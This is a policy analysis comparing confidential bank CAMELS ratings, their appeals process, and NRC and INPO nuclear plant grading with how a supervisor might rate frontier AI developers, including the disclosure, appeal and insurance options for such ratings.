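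### Which arguments apply to AI developers

An AI developer has no depositors, so the fear of runs mostly does not apply. Customers who read about a bad grade might move to a competitor, but companies that have built products on a model take time to switch, and the developer can keep operating while they do. Advocates of market discipline want a bad grade to drive away some customers. A developer with heavy debts could still get into trouble if its lenders refused to renew their loans.

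The argument about candour is stronger for AI developers than for banks. Examiners can learn a lot about a bank from loan files it has to keep anyway. Much of what matters at an AI developer may exist only as an engineer's worry about an odd test result, and the engineer's employer may be about to sell shares to the public. Examiners would also hesitate to announce a rating of 4 just before a share sale.

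Confidentiality would also protect security details, a reason that hardly features in the debate over bank grades. An examiner's report might describe which data centre is easiest to enter or which wording defeats a model's safeguards, and a thief could use either. Banks have a smaller version of this problem. *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data* (Sanneh, 2026) reported in July that bank regulators would restrict how they send and store the most sensitive records, and would sometimes review them at the bank instead. An AI supervisor could likewise leave detailed security evidence at the developer and take away only its conclusions. Confidentiality also depends on the security of the supervisor's own computers. *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks* (Pape, 2026) notes that a binding rule gives banks 36 hours to report a serious breach, while regulators have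 promised to tell banks about breaches of the regulators' own systems within 72 hours, but only in an unenforceable memo.

Keeping a developer's rating fully secret is harder to defend if the developer sells shares. Buyers would reasonably want to know if the supervisor had found its risk management deficient. If the law kept the rating secret, as it does for banks, the developer would still have to disclose the serious problems behind it. But investors can look up a bank's capital and overdue loans every quarter, while AI developers publish no comparable figures on safety. An executive who knew about an unpublished rating of 4 could also sell shares before buyers found out. Insider-trading law forbids this, but outsiders would find it hard to notice.

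### Four ways to handle an AI rating

| Option | Main benefit | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Full secrecy | Protects candour and security findings | Nobody outside can check the grader |
| Release of the composite after 180 days | Lets outsiders check the grader | May describe models that the developer has replaced |
| Immediate release of the composite without reasons | Gives customers and investors current information | Makes examiners reluctant to give bad grades |
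| Disclosure only to governments and insurers | Reaches people who can act on it | Leaves the public relying on them |

To keep ratings fully secret, the rules would have to bar developers as well as the supervisor from disclosing them. If developers could choose to announce their grades, those with a 1 would do so immediately, those with a 2 would follow to avoid looking worse, and customers would assume that any developer still silent had a 3 or worse. With a dozen developers, this might take a few days. Even publishing the number of developers with each grade would be risky. If the supervisor disclosed that one developer had a 4, the other eleven would have a strong reason to deny that it was them.

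Delaying publication would make ratings less useful for AI than for banking, because a developer may release several models in six months. A six-month-old rating would be little help to a customer choosing between models. It would still show whether the supervisor had been too generous to a developer that later had a serious incident. By then the developer should have fixed the weaknesses that an attacker could use, but the supervisor would need the power to postpone publication if the developer hadn't.

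If supervisors published only a composite rating, without the reasons for it, the public would learn more than it does from the existing scorecards but would not know whether a 3 came from weak security or a careless board. Withholding the reasons partly protects developers, since thieves could use published security grades to choose which company to target first. It also makes a rating hard to dispute, because a developer that thought its 3 was wrong would have to reveal confidential findings to explain why.

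Bank regulators are moving towards limited disclosure. According to Mondaq's *OCC Follows FDIC In Proposing More Practical Rules*, the OCC's and FDIC's 2026 proposals would let a bank share confidential supervisory information with up to three possible merger partners under a confidentiality agreement, without first asking the agency. The partner would have to give up any claim against the agency if the information proved wrong. An AI developer could share its grade with insurers and other governments on similar terms, much as the American nuclear industry shares its confidential plant ratings with its own insurer.

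An insurer that knew a developer's rating could charge more for a bad one, as the FDIC does with banks, but anyone who learned of a sudden rise in the premium might infer the rating. In 2005, American bank regulators reminded banks not to tell insurers their ratings, after some insurers had asked for them when selling liability cover for directors. A government could also act on a bad rating, but if it buys the developer's models, it has its own reasons to keep the rating quiet.

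The options could be combined by showing governments and insurers the full rating immediately, publishing the composite after 180 days, and keeping the security evidence at the developer. Examiners would still expect each grade to become public eventually, so they would be somewhat less free to downgrade on a suspicion. In return, outsiders could compare the grades with what later happened at each developer.

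## How a bank can contest its rating

A bank that thinks its rating is wrong has to persuade the agency that rated it or, in rare cases, a court. It can't campaign against the rating in public, because the rating is confidential. Law professor Julie Andersen Hill's *When Bank Examiners Get It Wrong* (2015) cites a 1999 case in which the FDIC upheld a finding that a bank had broken the confidentiality rules by copying members of Congress on its appeal.

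### Before the report is final

If Alder Ford wants to overturn Lund's composite rating of 3, its best chance comes before the FDIC issues the report, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Challenging Banking Agency Examination Results*, a 2026 guide for banks by a lawyer at Cravath, Swaine & Moore. The bank would send Lund the guarantor's accounts, explain why it considers the late loan review a minor lapse and, if he keeps the rating, take the same evidence to the regional office. Holding evidence back would be unwise, because each agency at least partly limits an appeal to the information examiners had when they decided.

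The bank could also go to the ombudsman, an official who hears complaints about the agency and tries to settle them. The Riegle Act of 1994 requires each federal banking agency to have one. At the FDIC and the Federal Reserve, the ombudsman can take a complaint to senior staff or help with talks about a possible downgrade, but does not decide appeals. The OCC's ombudsman has decided appeals since 1993. The first, Samuel Golden, told Hill that he or his staff visited about 95% of the banks that appealed. He could also make a decision harsher, so an appeal could leave a bank with a worse grade.

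### The formal appeal

The Riegle Act also requires each agency to offer an appeal to an official who does not report, directly or indirectly, to the person who made the decision. Banks can appeal their examination ratings, the adequacy of their loan-loss reserves and the classification of significant loans. They can't use this process to appeal a decision to close them or to take prompt corrective action. The law does not specify how much weight the reviewer should give to the examiner's view, and the agencies have set different standards.

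| | FDIC, since August 2026 | Federal Reserve, since 2020 | OCC, existing process | OCC, proposed in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer | Director of the division that examined the bank | Panel from other Reserve Banks | Deputy comptroller or ombudsman, as the bank prefers | Deputy comptroller or Appeals Board |
| Final reviewer | Three-member panel of the Office of Supervisory Appeals | Second panel | Ombudsman | Appeals Board |
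| Deference to the examiner | None | None at the first level | Guidance unclear | None |

In a "de novo" review, the reviewer decides the question afresh. Under a more deferential standard, the reviewer asks only whether the examiner's decision was reasonable. Hill compared the regional Federal Reserve Banks' policies and found that New York promised a de novo review, Kansas City said its reviewers would usually not give one, and several others did not address the question. A bank's chances of winning an appeal could therefore depend on its region.

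A de novo review would help Alder Ford less than it seems to, because the FDIC's *Guidelines for Appeals of Material Supervisory Determinations* put the burden of proof on the bank. The 1996 text permits both Ortiz's 2 and Lund's 3. If the reviewers also think the evidence could support either grade, the bank has not proved the 3 wrong.

The FDIC's final reviewers consider only the facts as they stood when the examiners decided, though they accept evidence of those facts that was found later. Suppose Alder Ford's overdue loan review ends in the spring and shows that the office loans were sound on the day Lund graded them. The reviewers could consider that finding, but they could not give the bank credit for having finished the review. They also can't change FDIC policy. If a bank uses its appeal to request a different rule, the FDIC's lawyers refer the request to the chairman's office.

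Banks have between 10 and 60 days to file an appeal, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog, with the 10-day limit applying to informal appeals to a local OCC office. The agencies may take much longer to decide. Under the FDIC's 2012 timetable, the division director had 45 days, and the final committee had 90 more to meet and another 45 to write its decision. That comes to six months, not counting the time the bank needed to prepare its case.

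The rating normally stands during an appeal, so Alder Ford would keep paying the higher premium. The OCC's ombudsman may suspend a decision until the appeal is resolved, but the second ombudsman, Larry Hattix, told Hill that this was generally appropriate only if complying would irreparably harm the bank. The OCC's proposal would set standards for these suspensions and for expedited appeals, according to JD Supra's *OCC proposes overhaul of appeals process*.

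### An independent office, created twice

Until 2026, apart from an interruption that began in 2021, the FDIC's final reviewers of appeals were a committee of its own board members and senior officials. A column in ABA Banking Journal compared this unfavourably with the National Football League, where the officials who review a disputed call are not the ones who made it. In January 2021 the FDIC replaced the committee with an Office of Supervisory Appeals, staffed by people with experience of bank supervision. In May 2022, under new leadership, the FDIC abolished the office, which had not yet considered any appeals, and brought back the committee.

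The FDIC's board voted in January 2026 to revive the office, and it opened on 4 August with three reviewing officials, according to Orrick's *FDIC announces Office of Supervisory Appeals is operational* (2026). Each panel of three must include someone who has worked as a supervisor or examiner and someone who has worked in the industry. Current FDIC employees can't serve. The same three people will presumably hear every appeal, which should make their decisions consistent.

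The office is more independent than the committee was, but it reports to the chairman's office. The FDIC's lawyers check each decision before the office issues it, and the panel must revise the decision if they find a conflict with law or FDIC policy. A bank still has to go to the division director first. Hill had recommended letting banks skip that step, as the OCC does, because the director oversees the examiners whose work is in dispute.

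The FDIC has also widened what banks can appeal. From 2008 it refused to hear appeals about the facts behind a formal enforcement action. This excluded many of the banks with the most at stake, since banks rated 3 or worse are often under such an action. The new rules allow these appeals in certain cases, according to National Mortgage News' *FDIC adds banker to regulatory appeals board in final rule*. Banks can also contest a finding that they have not complied with an informal agreement.

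The OCC's proposal would move the final decision from the ombudsman, who would become a neutral go-between, to an Appeals Board. Its members would be the chief national bank examiner, who is a senior OCC official, and two outsiders serving fixed terms, according to FindKnowDo's *OCC Proposes Changes to Appeals Process on Supervisory Determinations*. The American Bankers Association supported the plan but wanted the OCC to choose three members for each case from a pool of independent appointees. It also asked for a set procedure for cases where the Comptroller overturns the board, as ABA Banking Journal reported. The proposal was not yet final in mid-2026. The Federal Reserve has made no comparable change since 2020.

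### How few banks appeal and how they fare

Hill gathered the agencies' appeal records up to 2012, partly through freedom of information requests. The FDIC figures in the table include appeals that ended with a division director.

| Agency and period | Appeals | Examiners upheld | Bank won | Mixed result | Withdrawn or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCC, 1994–2012 | 157 | 90 | 31 | 32 | 4 |
| Federal Reserve, 2001–2012 | 25 | 17 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
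| FDIC, 2005–2012 | 58 | 35 | 2 | 3 | 18 |

Banks won at least something in 40% of appeals to the OCC's ombudsman, 20% at the Federal Reserve and 9% at the FDIC. Only the OCC let banks go straight to a standing reviewer outside the examination staff, so the pattern fits Hill's case for independence. The evidence is weak, though, because the agencies supervise different banks and the records cover different years. A low success rate doesn't prove bias either, because examiners may correct their clearest mistakes during the early discussions, leaving mostly weak cases for the formal appeal.

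Few banks appeal. In 2012 the OCC supervised 1,783 banks, and its ombudsman decided nine appeals. The OCC's latest figure, published with its 2026 proposal, is that about 1% of institutions use the process.

Banks that appeal mostly dispute the judgements with the heaviest consequences. In the OCC cases that disclosed the grade, 79 of the 140 disputed ratings were 3s. Banks contested the composite 37 times, management 32 times and sensitivity to market risk only 11 times. Hill argues that banks contest the composite and management grades most because they are the most subjective. But those two grades also decide whether a bank qualifies as well managed, so the counts can't show which reason matters more.

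The surveys Hill cites suggest that many dissatisfied institutions do not appeal, though officials at the agency that supervises credit unions took the small number of appeals as a sign that examiners were doing well. In a 2010 survey of credit unions, 21% said that they had wanted to appeal but did not. About two-thirds of those feared retaliation by examiners, and nearly as many thought an appeal would make no difference. In a 2011 survey of more than 1,000 banks, over 30% were dissatisfied with their latest examination. Unhappy institutions are more likely to answer such surveys, so the true shares are probably lower, but they would have to be far lower to match the number of appeals.

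No one knows how often examiners retaliate. The OCC's ombudsman contacts a bank 60 days after deciding its appeal and again 60 days after its next examination, and Hattix said he had sent a few complaints to the inspector general. Some Federal Reserve Banks keep the examiners involved off the bank's next examination. The FDIC's guidelines prohibit retaliation and direct complaints to its ombudsman, according to White & Case's *FDIC amends its supervisory appeals review process*. But retaliation would usually look like an ordinary low grade, which is hard to prove wrong. Barring the same examiners from returning is therefore probably more effective than threatening them with discipline.

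Some appeals succeed. In 2012 the Federal Reserve's board overruled the Richmond Reserve Bank and let Waccamaw Bank count $8.4 million from a sale of preferred shares as capital, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog. Waccamaw failed, and the inspector general's review of the failure led the Federal Reserve to overhaul its appeals process in 2020. In 2023 the FDIC withdrew a finding that another bank had broken the rules on lending to its chairman.

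### Whether a bank can sue

Federal courts review only an agency's "final" actions, and a rating is usually a step towards something else, such as a premium or an enforcement order. In a 2004 case, a federal appeals court dismissed a bank's suit against the OCC because the bank had not first appealed internally. The court suggested that a bank could sue after an internal appeal, but Hill found no bank that had done so.

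The leading case is Builders Bank v. FDIC, which the federal appeals court in Chicago decided in 2017. The trial judge had dismissed the bank's suit over its CAMELS rating, and the appeals court sent the case back without deciding whether the bank deserved a better rating. It held that the bank had a real stake in the dispute because ratings affect deposit-insurance premiums, but added that assigning a rating "does not appear to be a final decision". A court might still review the rating later, for example if the agency relied on it in an order telling the bank to change its practices.

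Law professor Todd Phillips argues in *Litigating Supervisory Ratings* that this leaves a gap, because agencies rely on one another's ratings. The FDIC uses the OCC's ratings to set premiums, so a national bank that waited for its premium before suing would be suing the FDIC over another agency's judgement. The Federal Reserve's LFI ratings may never become reviewable on their own, because only the Federal Reserve uses them. If banks could instead sue as soon as they received a rating, no one would yet know how it would affect them, and judges might be reluctant to hear the case. Phillips thinks Congress may have to settle the matter. Letting banks sue once a rating has harmed them seems better, since the court could hear from the agency that assigned it.

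Even if a bank gets into court, judges give supervisors wide discretion. Contesting a formal enforcement action can take two to five years, during which examiners keep visiting and grading the bank.

### Contesting an AI developer's grade

These delays would matter more to an AI developer than to a bank. Alder Ford loses $170,000 a year while it contests its composite, but could in principle get the money back if it wins. An AI developer whose grade blocked the release of a model might lose its lead to competitors within weeks, so even a correct decision after six months could be useless to it.

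One remedy is to suspend the rating's consequences during the appeal. Suppose, with invented figures, that the developer loses $4 million for each day its model is blocked and that the rating has a 20% chance of being wrong, the rate at which banks won outright before the OCC's ombudsman. Letting the developer release the model during the appeal would save an expected $800,000 a day. But in the other 80% of cases the supervisor was right to block the model, so suspension is worthwhile only if releasing such a model would do less than $1 million of expected harm a day. A one-in-10,000 daily chance of a $10 billion disaster is enough to reach that limit.

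The case for suspending the block during an appeal is strongest when the developer can undo the release. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but not one whose weights it has published, and withdrawal doesn't reverse harm already done. A supervisor could allow a limited release to known customers during the appeal and continue to block any wider release.

The threat from competitors is also weaker than developers are likely to claim. If the same supervisor grades the competitors, they must meet the same standard before releasing a similar model, and customers lose little by waiting. Developers have a serious argument when a competitor is outside the supervisor's reach, because blocking one developer protects the public less if a similar model will soon be available anyway.

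Another remedy is to leave the block in place and review it afterwards, as courts do with most agency decisions. This avoids releasing a dangerous model by mistake, but it gives the developer almost nothing if the supervisor was wrong. A later ruling could still clear the developer's record and deter the supervisor from repeating the mistake. The developer could sue more easily than a bank can, because a grade that automatically blocks a release has an immediate legal effect. A law that created the rating should state explicitly that developers can sue, to avoid the uncertainty that Phillips describes.

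A fast expert panel would shorten wrongful delays or, if the supervisor has suspended the block, the period of exposure to risk. A panel could realistically decide in ten working days if it reviewed only the disputed finding and had the examiners' evidence from the first day. Its members would need to be able to judge a dangerous-capability test or a security assessment, and most people who can have worked for or advised a developer. The FDIC wants industry experience on its panels and handles conflicts by having members step aside. With only about a dozen developers, an AI panel would need a larger pool of reviewers than the FDIC's three to do the same.

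Developers should also have a way to get a grade changed without going to the panel. A developer that has repaired a faulty filter in four days claims that its grade is out of date, not that it was wrong. The FDIC's rule against considering later repairs would suit an AI panel if examiners had to retest the repaired safeguard within a few days.

A fast panel therefore seems the best first step, with the block in place for anything irreversible and a court available later. It also gives some protection against officials who mark down a company because its executives have criticised the government or refused it a contract. FDIC chairman Travis Hill (2026), in *Guidelines to Establish the Office of Supervisory Appeals*, said the aim was an "independent, apolitical, and consistent appeals process". Yet the FDIC created, abolished and revived that office within five years. A panel for AI developers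 would be safer if a statute created it, its members' terms outlasted any one administration, and an agency head who overruled it had to give written reasons to a court.

Political grading can also be too generous to developers the government favours, and no developer would appeal against a better grade than it had earned. If only developers can appeal, the panel will correct harsh mistakes but not generous ones, and examiners who dislike losing appeals may become more lenient. Golden's power to make a grade worse partly addressed this problem, though it may also have discouraged banks with good cases from appealing. An AI panel could instead hear appeals from examiners whose superiors had improved a grade over their objections.

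## Graded oversight of nuclear power plants

Banks that contest their ratings mostly dispute judgements, such as whether a management weakness deserves a 2 or a 3. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses American reactors, leaves its inspectors less room for judgement when it grades a plant, and it publishes most of the results. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry created after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, also grades the plants. It relies on the judgement of experienced evaluators who visit them and, like bank supervisors, keeps its grades confidential.

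### How a fault gets its colour

The NRC has run its Reactor Oversight Process since April 2000. It divides safety into seven areas, called cornerstones, which the NRC's *Quarterly Performance Summary* lists for each plant. Four concern the reactor: events that could start an accident, systems that would limit one, barriers that contain radioactive material, and emergency preparedness. Two cover the radiation exposure of workers and of the public, and the last is security.

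The NRC collects two kinds of evidence for the cornerstones. Performance indicators are figures that the companies report every quarter. The reporting is voluntary, according to the NRC's *Plant Summaries*. One indicator is the number of unplanned emergency shutdowns per 7,000 hours of operation. It is green up to 3, white above 3, yellow above 6 and red above 25. A reactor with four such shutdowns in 7,500 hours would have a rate of 3.7, so its indicator would be white. Inspection findings are faults that the company should have prevented. They come from the two inspectors whom the NRC stations at each plant and from visiting specialists.

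The NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026), the rulebook for grading plants, defines a green finding as one of very low safety significance, white as low, yellow as moderate and red as high. For most faults in the reactor's equipment, analysts use a computer model of the plant to estimate how much the fault raised the yearly chance of core damage, or overheating that ruins the fuel. An increase of less than one in a million is green, up to one in 100,000 is white, up to one in 10,000 is yellow, and anything larger is red.

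Suppose, with invented figures, that a broken backup pump raises a reactor's chance of core damage by 50 in a million per year. If the pump was broken for 30 days, the increase is 50 × 30/365, or about 4 in a million, and the finding is white. If it was broken for 120 days, the increase is about 16 in a million and the finding is yellow. The company and the inspectors may still disagree, but about something specific, such as the date the pump failed or the chance that an operator could have repaired it in time. The method works less well for security and emergency planning, where the NRC relies more on decision charts than on calculated risk.

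### What each colour sets off

The colours determine a plant's column in a table called the action matrix, and the column determines what the NRC does. The version below took effect in May 2026.

| Column | What puts a plant there | Extra inspection | Other consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everything green, apart from white findings that the company identified itself | None | None |
| 2 | One or more other whites | Review of the company's analysis of the cause | Discussion with a regional manager |
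| 3 | One yellow | Wider review, including how far the problem extends | Public meeting with the regional head |
| 4 | Two or more yellows, or one red | Broad inspection that includes the plant's safety culture | Written commitments, a meeting with the NRC's commissioners and possibly an order |
| 5 | The NRC lacks reasonable assurance that the company can or will run the plant safely | Special oversight until restart | Shutdown order |

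Only the fifth column depends on an overall judgement like the one behind a CAMELS composite. Good results in six cornerstones don't offset a red in the seventh. An official who wants to depart from the table needs approval from the NRC's most senior staff member, who must inform the commissioners. To avoid the double counting that troubles bank supervisors, the NRC counts a fault only once if it causes both a bad indicator and a bad finding, using whichever puts the plant in the more serious column.

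In 2025 Waterford, a plant in Louisiana, went through the mildest form of increased oversight. It moved to the second column between April and June and returned to the first between July and September, after resolving what NRC (2026) described as issues of low safety significance. The NRC counts a white finding from the start of the quarter in which inspectors presented it, even if it settles the colour later. The company must then find the cause, and inspectors must be satisfied with its analysis and remedy. Until they are, the finding stays open and the plant stays in the column. An appeal does not suspend the placement.

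A yellow finding would have put Waterford in the third column, and a second yellow in the fourth. In one of the rulebook's examples, a plant resolves a yellow finding midway through the first quarter, and in March inspectors report a new fault that the NRC later grades yellow. The plant enters the fourth column effective 1 January, because both findings count for that quarter.

Moving from the first column to the second has little effect on a plant. In 2026, up to June, inspectors spent an average of 637 hours at each reactor in the first column and 676 at each in the second, a difference of 6%. A bank whose composite falls from 2 to 3 may pay a higher premium and lose a merger. NRC inspectors therefore have less reason than bank examiners to hesitate over a justified white finding, although the company will dislike the publicity.

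The NRC does not grade management separately. Inspectors label findings with contributing causes, such as human error or a failure to find and fix problems. If a plant has 20 findings linked to human error in a year, or 12 linked to a failure to find and fix problems, the NRC records a "theme". A theme that appears in three assessments in a row becomes an open issue, and the NRC may eventually ask for a study of the plant's safety culture or meet the company's board. Themes and open issues do not move the plant to a worse column. Weak management does so only when it produces a fault with significant risk. This standard is close to the threshold of material financial risk that the FFIEC proposed for CAMELS in May 2026.

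### Fewer inspections since 2025

At the end of 2025, 90 of the 95 reactors were in the first column, five were in the second and none was in a lower column. A year earlier, 85 of 94 were in the first column, according to NRC (2025). The NRC's report for April to June 2026 adds Grand Gulf in Mississippi to the second column and records no plant leaving it, so by then 89 reactors were apparently in the first column and six in the second.

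The improvement during 2025 may partly reflect lighter inspection. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) reports that in 2025 the NRC told inspectors to complete the minimum number of checks under each procedure, instead of the middle figure they had previously aimed for. Early in 2026 the commissioners also changed two rules in the action matrix. A white finding no longer counts if the company identified the fault, and several whites no longer move a plant into the third column. The first of these changes gives companies a reason to look for their own faults, which is valuable in any system that depends on reporting. But both will improve the published totals even if no reactor becomes safer, so later counts will not be comparable with earlier ones.

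On 25 March 2026 the commissioners approved a larger cut in routine inspections. According to the NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, baseline inspection hours will fall by 38%, counting the 2025 changes and cuts to security inspections. The NRC's staff had proposed a combined engineering inspection every year, but the commissioners chose every three years. The NRC will also eventually stop staging its own mock attacks on plants and instead watch exercises that the companies run.

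The NRC argues for cutting some inspections because performance has improved since 2000 and those inspections produced very few findings. Few findings support the cuts if plants would have had few problems anyway, but plants may have kept their equipment in order because they expected to be inspected. The NRC's reasoning is even weaker for the inspection of how well a plant finds and fixes its own problems, which has produced more findings than any other. The agency will conduct it every three years instead of every two, with a team of two instead of four.

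The NRC will also document fewer findings of very low significance. These findings count towards the totals of 20 and 12, so fewer plants should reach the level at which the NRC begins to ask about their culture. It is too early to measure the effects. Inspectors spent 84,457 hours on baseline inspection in the first half of 2026, only slightly less than half the 184,433 hours they spent in all of 2025.

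The commissioners also decided that staff can generally make future changes to the process without a vote. *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activites in Calendar Year 2025*, a memo by NRC branch chief Aird, reports that the staff asked to suspend some of their yearly reviews of the process for 2024 and 2025 because a 2024 law already required similar work. Fixed rules limit what an inspector can do with a particular plant, but they offer less protection against a policy change that applies to every plant.

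### How INPO's grades put pressure on executives

The official inquiry into Three Mile Island concluded that meeting regulatory requirements was not enough. According to GAO, the industry responded by creating INPO to help utilities improve safety. INPO's governing board consists of senior executives from its member companies, most of them chief executives. This is a conflict of interest because the members supervise the body that grades them.

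INPO's teams include employees borrowed from other plants. Bradshaw (2021), a union representative, described a two-week visit to Nine Mile Point in New York by 20 evaluators, who followed jobs across the site and reported five strengths and two areas for improvement. INPO graded plants from 1 (best) to 4, and Nine Mile Point had a 2.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) gives its grade first to the people who can act on it. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reports that chief executives had to attend a meeting about the evaluations. The chairman of American Electric Power, which owned two reactors and dozens of other power plants, said that he always knew what was happening at the reactors but was less sure about two of his coal-fired units. According to slides published by CSIS, a Washington research organisation, INPO can then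 take its concerns to the company's board, its pressure can lead to a shutdown, and its grade affects the price and extent of the plant's insurance. The insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, is a mutual owned by the utilities, so they share the cost of one another's accidents.

Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) explains why competent executives submitted to grading by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). After Three Mile Island, each utility understood that an accident at the worst plant could turn the public and the regulator against all of them. INPO used that shared fear to establish common standards, which Rees calls an industrial morality. In his account, INPO's president showed the assembled chief executives every plant's grade by name. An executive could ignore a regulator's letter more easily than his peers' disapproval.

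Rees's evidence also shows the limits of peer pressure. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then wrote to the company's board blaming senior management, and the top executives soon left. Rees concludes that INPO's authority depended on the NRC's power in the background. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* gives more of the credit for the industry's safety culture to protesters who learned enough engineering to identify each plant's faults.

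### Davis-Besse

In March 2002, workers repairing the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a cavity in the steel lid of its reactor. Boric acid in the cooling water had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through about six inches of steel. Only a stainless-steel lining about a third of an inch thick, which was not designed for the purpose, was left to hold back water at roughly 150 times atmospheric pressure.

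There had been signs for years. Acid deposits and rust clogged the filters of the radiation monitors so quickly that staff had to replace them every other day, but the company treated this as a nuisance and did not find the source. The NRC's latest assessments had put the plant in the top column. An NRC task force later concluded that the agency had failed to bring together information it already had about the plant.

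The NRC also had the legal power to order a shutdown but did not use it. In the autumn of 2001, after similar reactors had developed cracked nozzles, its staff drafted an order requiring Davis-Besse to shut down for inspection by the end of the year. The company asked for more time, and the NRC let the plant run until mid-February. The agency's inspector general later found that concern about the cost to the company had strongly influenced this decision.

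In 2003 the NRC graded the fault red. It later estimated that the chance of core damage in the plant's last year of operation had been about 6 in 1,000, some sixty times the threshold for red. The risk model thus produced a high estimate once the fault was known. But the colours reflect only faults that somebody has found, so a plant that is bad at finding them may stay green. The threshold proposed for CAMELS has the same weakness.

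INPO's performance is harder to judge because its grade for Davis-Besse before 2002 is confidential, and outsiders can confirm only the NRC's favourable grade. INPO's visits had not led the company to find the leak. INPO later told its members that people at every level of the plant had moved from upholding high standards to justifying minimum ones, which is the kind of change its visitors are supposed to notice. Either INPO gave the plant a good grade and misjudged it, or it gave a poor grade and the pressure on the chief executive failed.

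According to the rulebook's revision history, the NRC added guidance on using independent assessments in 2004, as the Davis-Besse task force had recommended, and gave safety culture a larger place in the process in 2006. The 2026 cut to the team that checks how plants find and fix problems reduces scrutiny of the same weakness. However, the NRC already inspected how plants handled their own problems before 2002 and still missed the one at Davis-Besse, so the number of visits may matter less than whether inspectors recognise a problem when they see it.

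### Whether better grades mean safer plants

No American commercial reactor has had a meltdown since 1979, so researchers cannot test the grades against the accident the grades are meant to prevent. American reactors have run for roughly 2,500 reactor-years since 2000. At the usual 95% confidence level, that record is compatible with a yearly meltdown risk of up to 0.12% per reactor. This is more than a thousand times the increase in risk that turns a finding white. The boundaries between colours are therefore based on the risk models and on engineers' knowledge of how equipment fails.

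Studies have to use less serious events. *Exploring the Relationship Between Safety Culture and Safety Performance in U.S. Nuclear Power Operations* (Morrow, Koves and Barnes, 2014) compared a survey of staff at nearly every American plant with the NRC's performance data. Plants whose staff described a better safety culture tended to do better on some of the measures taken at about the same time. This gives some support to INPO's interest in culture, but the study used a survey rather than INPO's grades. A good record may also lead staff to describe their plant favourably.

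Supporters of INPO point to the industry's long improvement. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety* quotes the presidential commission on the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which credited INPO with part of a sixfold fall in radiation accident rates since the 1980s. But the trend covers every plant, and over the same years the NRC's rules changed, equipment improved and the industry gained experience. Comparing plants with different INPO grades would be more informative, but INPO and its members hold the data.

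### What AI developers share with reactor operators

There are only a dozen or so frontier AI developers, so their chief executives could meet and compare grades. A catastrophe caused by one company's model would probably bring restrictions on all of them, so each has some interest in the others' safety. INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* gives this kind of shared risk as the reason utilities committed themselves to INPO.

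But AI developers have a weaker interest in each other's safety. When the utilities founded INPO, most of them were regional monopolies, so a company in Ohio gained no customers from a failure in Pennsylvania and lost nothing by sharing what it knew. An AI developer might gain customers from a competitor's accident. If developers borrowed evaluators from each other, as INPO's members do, they would also see how their competitors train models. The oil spill commission recommended an INPO for offshore drilling but recognised that oil companies would want to protect their proprietary technology. The industry set up a Center for Offshore Safety in 2011, but placed it within its own lobbying association. AI developers could partly avoid revealing their methods to competitors by using former employees or independent engineers as evaluators, but these evaluators would have less influence with chief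 executives.

The NRC's method depends on a settled technology, and AI models change much faster than reactors do. NRC inspectors know how a pump in a large water-cooled reactor fails because they have decades of records from similar pumps. The method may not transfer even to new reactor designs. Morgan Lewis notes that oversight of advanced reactors may look significantly different and may not need resident inspectors.

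Nobody has a risk model for AI that could convert a fault into a yearly probability of disaster. An examiner can measure how often testers get past a model's safeguards, but not how often a real attacker who did so would succeed in causing mass harm. If a supervisor copied the NRC's four colours, a yellow rating would be no more objective than a bank's rating of 3. Simple counts, like the NRC's indicator for emergency shutdowns, would be easier to copy.

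AI developers also have no licence for a supervisor to suspend. The last two columns of the action matrix matter because the NRC can shut down a reactor. Rees's account of Peach Bottom suggests that private pressure works much better when a regulator has that power.

Developers could more easily create the common insurer they lack. A mutual would give each developer a financial stake in the others' safety. The largest might prefer to cover their own losses, so a government might have to make membership compulsory. The lack of past disasters would make premiums hard to calculate, but the nuclear mutual had the same difficulty and could use INPO's grades to set them.

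## Which financial components have a counterpart at an AI developer

Five of the six CAMELS components mainly concern a bank's finances, and an AI supervisor would have to decide whether any of them is worth copying. The choice of CAMELS version hardly affects that decision, because the FFIEC kept all six components in its December 2026 revision. One of the five is capital, and its counterpart could be a mutual insurer that pays for harm caused by its members' models, up to a limit, much as a bank's capital covers losses on bad loans. Nobody appears to have published a version of CAMELS for AI developers. Researchers have proposed insurance schemes and safety buffers, but most of the other suggested counterparts are untested.

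### Capital as money for victims

The most literal counterpart to a bank's loss-absorbing capital is the money a developer could pay to people harmed by its models. Anthropic, which filed for a stock-market listing on 26 October 2026, had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit* (2026). By comparison, none of the incidents recently disclosed by leading developers caused more than $1 billion in damage, according to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a note by the law firm Baker Botts.

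But Anthropic has not set this money aside for victims. It has committed at least $518 billion to computing infrastructure over ten years, according to 24 Chasa's *Anthropic подаде документи за излизане на борсата* (2026), a Bulgarian report citing Reuters. For about 80% of this, Anthropic either cannot cancel or must pay even if it doesn't use the capacity. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the commentator thezvi, puts the commitments at roughly $800 billion. After a serious accident, victims would compete with suppliers for the same cash, so a supervisor should count only funds or insurance reserved for victims.

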